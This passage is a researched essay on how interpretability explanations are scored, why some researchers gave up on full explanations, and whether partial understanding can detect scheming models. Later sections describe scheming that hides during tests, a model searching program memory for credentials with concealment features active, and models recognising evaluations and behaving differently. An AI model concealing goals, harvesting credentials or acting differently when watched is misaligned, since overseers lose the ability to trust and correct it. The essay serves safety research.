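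In one case, the task is to add a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1. The program adds them all correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The proposed explanation, which is wrong, is that the program ignores the last number. Under this explanation, causal scrubbing therefore replaces the last number with one from another list chosen at random.

| True last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
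|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| +1 or −1 | the same number | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an error of 6, so the explanation scores (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. The swaps lower the error on some inputs and raise it equally on others, so the average shows neither effect. The researchers called this cancellation and expected it mainly where a network performs poorly, because a network that makes no errors can't improve on any input.

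Comparing the errors list by list would expose the mistake. In half of the cases the error changes by 2, so the average change is 1, not 0. One commenter wanted to go further and compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original outputs. Redwood's researchers had decided against this because they didn't want to have to explain noise. The commenter argued that what looks like noise on one set of inputs may matter on another. A leftover piece of memorisation might do no net harm on the test data but ruin the network's performance on new data. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an explanation to predict how a model will behave in new situations.

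Another proposal was to look for the permitted swaps that do the most damage, instead of choosing swaps at random. One of the post's authors thought this would avoid the cancellation in their examples but would probably give less information about how wrong an explanation is.

Correlated features cause a different kind of false pass. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't tell which one a component detects. Sam Marks, commenting on the 2023 debate, described how a model might represent "this statement is true" and "humans believe this statement" separately, even though the two agree on every statement people can label. He was concerned with classifiers trained on such labels, but an explanation that confused the two features would also pass causal scrubbing on those statements.

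Leaving something out can even raise an explanation's score. Some heads in the GPT-2 name circuit reduce the model's preference for the name that the other heads promote, perhaps to prevent errors when the usual rule doesn't apply. Redwood Research warned that on sentences where the rule does apply, these heads only hurt performance. Omitting them makes the rest of the explanation look more complete than it is.

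An explanation can also be true but leave out too much detail. For example, the explanation that some part of a network sorts a list passes whichever sorting method the network uses. Causal scrubbing can distinguish the methods only if the explanation includes the intermediate steps. Two methods that agree on every test input may also behave differently on new ones, so Pitfalls describes an explanation as "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

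Because of these errors, a high score needs support from other evidence, such as results on individual inputs or on a dataset that separates the correlated features. The errors are not a reason to accept an explanation with a low score.

### How researchers test circuits now

Later work mostly moved away from a single number for a whole explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied separate statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests checked whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on anything outside the circuit, and whether the circuit contains parts it doesn't need. Circuits built into a network by hand did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

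Miller and colleagues showed in the same year that a circuit's score depends on the ablation method. Similarly, the name circuit's score fell from 87% to 50% or less under causal scrubbing. A good score also doesn't show that a circuit is unique, since a different set of components might score equally well.

By 2025, researchers also had a shared benchmark for methods that find circuits. The most successful methods either estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to keep. The benchmark also tested methods for locating specific concepts, including sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features did no better than the network's original dimensions, while methods that used labelled examples did better. In the 2023 debate, Nanda had suggested that networks might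 look messy because single neurons and heads mix several features, and he had hoped that sparse autoencoders might separate them.

A useful control is to run the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for such a network. When Marks and his collaborators tried this with sparse autoencoders on a small language model, however, the features from the random network mostly had no visible pattern, while those from the trained network had much clearer ones.

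In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make networks easier to explain by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each component has few connections. On simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right mark, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. To measure this, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and found how small the circuit could be while still reaching a fixed loss. They did not report the share of behaviour that the circuits explained.

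Anthropic's circuit tracing, also from 2025, works on a full-sized commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. Its researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That figure is the share of prompts the researchers themselves judged successful, so it can't be compared with a percentage of loss recovered.

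## Why Redwood staff gave up on full explanations, and what this means for safety arguments

A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, Redwood Research gave up interpretability and moved to other safety research. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt traced the decision to late 2022. They had believed that some of the explanations they tested were good, and were shaken by the scores. Shlegeris remembered walking around the empty classroom of Redwood's interpretability bootcamp during a week's holiday around that December, wondering whether the field made sense and getting more pessimistic the longer he thought.

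Greenblatt said he and his colleagues also felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature". Some papers had specific flaws, and others just gave the impression of more understanding than the researchers had. He acknowledged that he and his colleagues might not have read carefully enough. That seems partly right. For example, the paper on GPT-2's name circuit reported the tests its circuit failed, but the literature did include the claim of a "near-complete account" of small models.

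They also had a more practical worry. For the problems that interpretability was supposed to solve, they kept finding easier methods that didn't require a human-readable explanation. In one project, they tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) while a model was running. They began with complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, but simple baselines worked better.

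### How a small model chooses between "is" and "was"

Greenblatt's pessimism came largely from his unpublished study of how language models with two to four layers predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He picked this question because the prediction accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss, not because he expected a simple answer. He thinks most researchers instead choose easy behaviours and then highlight the parts of the model that are easiest to understand.

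Greenblatt rewrote the model as a sum, in which first-order terms capture what each word contributes to the prediction by itself and higher-order terms capture what words contribute in combination. He then read a great deal of web text as he tried to work out what each term was doing and which ones he could simplify or drop. The amount of computation grows quickly with the order of the terms. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and his team was trying to handle terms up to the fifth order. He got further with models he had customised to make the calculations easier.

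He found a long list of small rules. For instance, the model might attend more to a word if it was capitalised, while another term subtracted part of the effect. He could list many such rules but saw no easy way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

This also made him distrust a common kind of evidence, in which a researcher changes some component and the prediction changes as expected. The component is then part of how the model makes the prediction, but it may be one of a great many mechanisms, and not the most important one, even if it's tempting to report it as the whole explanation.

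Greenblatt's study is hard to weigh because nobody else can check it. He gave no figures, the models were tiny, and he wasn't sure he had been working at the right level of abstraction. His impression is that larger models are easier to explain in some ways, but mostly not. But Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described something similar in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact, but it probably also makes "basketball" more likely because the question contains the word "Jordan" and because basketball is a common sport.

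### Is there a level above the arithmetic?

A cell would also seem impossibly complicated if you described it atom by atom, so biologists describe it in terms of proteins. Shlegeris's explanation for why this works is that the parts of a protein are attached to each other, so they interact far more with one another than with anything else in the cell. You can therefore treat the protein as one thing without losing much.

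Greenblatt doubts that neural networks contain anything comparable to proteins in biology, because their architecture has no natural way to form clumps of activations that interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest. In his view, any description simpler than the mathematical description of the architecture loses a lot. If he is right, the low scores are due to the lack of a short, accurate explanation rather than to bad methods. He doesn't claim to know this, and he notes that proteins aren't an ideal level of description for many questions in biology either.

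The argument is about what architectures make natural, so it can't rule out structure that appears during training. John Wentworth, who expects much better explanations to be possible, argued in a comment on the 2023 debate that in most sciences a small set of variables determines an outcome almost completely. He would look for such variables inside networks and keep investigating whatever they don't explain until 99% is accounted for. Finding even one set would be progress, since it would rule out many other influences before anyone had a complete explanation.

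Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, described how researchers could miss a clean level that does exist. His example was a network that draws animals. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws the animal they describe. A sparse autoencoder might report features for "giraffe" and "elephant" in the second half. But that half uses only the fifty numbers, not the concept of a giraffe, and would draw a unicorn if someone set them correctly.

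The commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model does a huge number of different tasks, but only about one at a time. A list of the variables for every task would be longer than the list of activations, so the model has to reuse the same activations for different tasks. Sparse features might be a sensible way to separate those uses. Neither commenter had conclusive evidence from a large model, and the animal-drawing network is hypothetical.

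### Judging methods by what they are good for

In 2023, Shlegeris had said he didn't know what the causal scrubbing scores meant. His review of the project, written after the debate with Nanda, was much more definite. He still thought causal scrubbing was the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour someone has explained, but he considered its core contribution to be negative results. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and thought nobody would, so he considered measures of faithfulness unimportant. He wished Redwood had never worked on interpretability, and was glad that causal scrubbing had helped persuade it to stop.

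The scores show only that some early explanations left a lot out. The claim that nobody can do much better rests on the "is" and "was" study and the argument about proteins.

Shlegeris also thought that the work had had little influence. The method was annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad, so they had little reason to use it. Redwood had also failed to convince many researchers that a low score meant an explanation was wrong in an important way. Another researcher replied that there had been some follow-up: people had used causal scrubbing on many toy models with decent success, and two of them had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of public interpretability challenges. But this researcher agreed that the consistently poor scores were partly why the method hadn't caught on. The successes were on toy models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's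 point about larger models.

He recommended judging techniques by whether they help with practical problems, called downstream tasks, such as catching a model that tampers with the measurements people use to evaluate it. Nanda has come to a similar view. He told 80,000 Hours that if a technique lets one team find a model's hidden goal faster than other teams, he doesn't mind if its inventors missed some nuance. A commenter on the debate objected that this rewards whatever is easy to measure, when researchers should be trying to learn true things about models. Nanda answered that the tasks are meant for testing which research ideas work, not for training models.

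Shlegeris and Greenblatt are still interested in what goes on inside models. Shlegeris thinks Redwood should have acted like biologists with the first microscope, looking at things and reporting whatever was interesting. He would like a tool that trains a model on a single example and shows how its answers to other questions change. Greenblatt wants to study how models make decisions in pursuit of goals, for example by swapping activations in large parts of a network or retraining only some layers. He compares this to studying how crows make decisions, which people can do without knowing how crow neurons work.

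### What the unexplained part could hide

Full explanations seemed valuable for safety mainly because of scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. A scheming model behaves well when it thinks people are watching, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it can be trusted. If researchers understood everything the model computes, they could look for scheming directly.

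In the debate with Nanda, Greenblatt gave two reasons to doubt that this would work. First, if an explanation leaves out most of what the model computes, the scheming could be in the part it leaves out. Second, even a complete explanation might not be enough. It would probably be an enormous program whose pieces each make sense alone but could interact in unforeseen ways to produce scheming. Only a very clean overall organisation would rule this out, and he thought that very unlikely.

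He concluded that even if the field went well, its evidence would probably not shift his odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. He based this on judgement, not a calculation. If you start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4, a tenfold shift makes the odds 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. That would be extremely useful, but it would not come close to guaranteeing that the model isn't scheming.

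A tenfold shift is hard to get from a method that covers only part of the model. For example, a hypothetical tool might raise an alarm for 30% of scheming models and 1% of honest ones, with the initial chance of scheming again set at 20%.

| Result | Chance if the model is scheming | Chance if it is not | Chance of scheming after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30% | 1% | 88% |
| No alarm | 70% | 99% | 15% |

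An alarm from this mediocre tool is strong evidence of scheming, but silence barely changes the odds. The tool would have to catch about 90% of scheming models for silence to lower the odds tenfold. Greenblatt, who gave no numbers, also thought that finding scheming could be much easier than ruling it out, because interpretability might help researchers construct an input on which the model tries to take over. They could then run the model on that input and watch what it does, without having to trust the explanation that led them to it.

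How hard it is to rule out scheming depends partly on how much of the network it involves. The commenter Roger Dearnaley suggested that if scheming changes at least 1% of a model's circuits, and researchers can recognise an affected circuit, checking a few hundred random circuits should be enough. If 1% are affected, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing them all. But if only one circuit in 10,000 is affected, that chance rises to about 97%. Dearnaley's suggestion also assumes that researchers can recognise a suspicious circuit by looking at it alone, which Greenblatt's point about interactions calls into question.

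Nobody knows the real miss rate, and Shlegeris explained why it would be hard to measure. Researchers could deliberately build models that scheme and check whether their tools detect the scheming. If they limit how the builders may insert it, it may be much easier to find than scheming that arises naturally, so the test could make the tools look better than they are. If they set no limits, the builders can design scheming that defeats even tools that would have caught the natural kind, so the test could make the tools look worse than they are.

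### The case for partial understanding

Oliver Habryka, who moderated the debate, thought near-term interpretability could still catch obvious cases. He said that if someone asks a model an innocuous question with some connection to escaping human control, and neurons associated with murder and deception all fire, "this clearly tells you something". He accepted that this would miss most forms of deception. Shlegeris expected that simpler methods, such as questioning the model, would be reasonably likely to find the same evidence.

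Greenblatt's alternative was a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect something from a model's activations without having to explain how the model works. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, but said he would trust a feature from a sparse autoencoder somewhat more, if he could find one. He expected finding one to be difficult, because deception probably consists of many subtle features that overlap with how a model represents people in general.

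Probes can't easily distinguish what is true from what humans believe when the labels fit both. Sam Marks, who raised this problem, thought even a rough understanding of the model might help, for instance by showing that one of the two features depends on reasoning about people. He pointed to a study of an image classifier that relied on misleading cues. The researchers worked out roughly which attention heads handled features like texture and location, then disabled the ones most likely to be responsible. This made the classifier more reliable without better labels.

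Greenblatt suspected that this worked because the task was easy enough to do without much of the network. For a concept like truth, he could imagine researchers finding 30,000 features that all look somewhat like it and having no clear way to choose between them. Still, Marks's proposal doesn't depend on explaining 99% of anything, and incomplete understanding was useful in the image study.

By 2025, Nanda had also given up on the ambitious version of the field. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once hoped researchers might understand everything important that happens in a model. He said this "just hasn't worked out very well", and he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model that the rest would be too small to contain deception. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability is an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it is a "medium big deal".

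He therefore roughly agrees with Greenblatt about guarantees, but his conclusion is more optimistic. He doesn't think any other method can prove that a model isn't deceptive either, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them. So he wants a portfolio of imperfect methods, and thinks one that finds deception fairly reliably would be very valuable. This is a good reply to anyone who would drop interpretability because it can't give guarantees, but it doesn't address Shlegeris's other complaint, that simpler methods might do the same job.

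The evidence on that is mixed. In Nanda's favourite success, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams did. The winning team had a sparse autoencoder, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Greenblatt noted that such work has relied on noticing which individual features are active, without explaining the model in detail. He suspected that quite weak tools would have been enough.

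Nanda has also become "a big convert to probes". In one of his team's experiments, a probe detected harmful requests about 99.9% of the time, even though they were disguised to get past the model's refusals. He warned that people would be too impressed by this. The probe detected harmful intentions in the user rather than in the model, and nobody had yet tried hard to fool it.

### Evidence from model internals in 2026

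Greenblatt said in the podcast that he feared Anthropic was planning to rely on interpretability in a way that didn't make sense. Over the years he had heard people there talk as if it would probably solve all safety problems. The company's published safety case is more modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, but doesn't claim that the company understands its models well enough to rule it out. Its argument that severe misalignment isn't going unnoticed across many situations is based on experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones and the company's assessment of their alignment.

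Full understanding appears in the report mainly as an ideal. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the report's definition of misalignment, which depends partly on whether a reasonable person would object to what the model is computing if they fully understood the situation, perhaps with the help of "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

Anthropic does use existing interpretability tools, and its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, combined them with simulated scenarios. Its researchers also looked inside Claude Mythos Preview during episodes of misbehaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings, reports that the model had searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. This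 is close to what Habryka had in mind, except that the misbehaviour was already visible. The features are evidence about what the model was doing, but they don't show that researchers would have noticed a model that hid its actions better.

Another use is to check whether a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic says its own case is weak on this point because models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks such awareness could undermine the alignment assessment quite a bit, and far more if a model is dangerously misaligned.

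An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that Claude internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

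Here, the evidence from inside the model makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. It is unclear how much less, because, as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, the results make it look safer than it is, but the 43% matters much less if the awareness only changes harmless choices.
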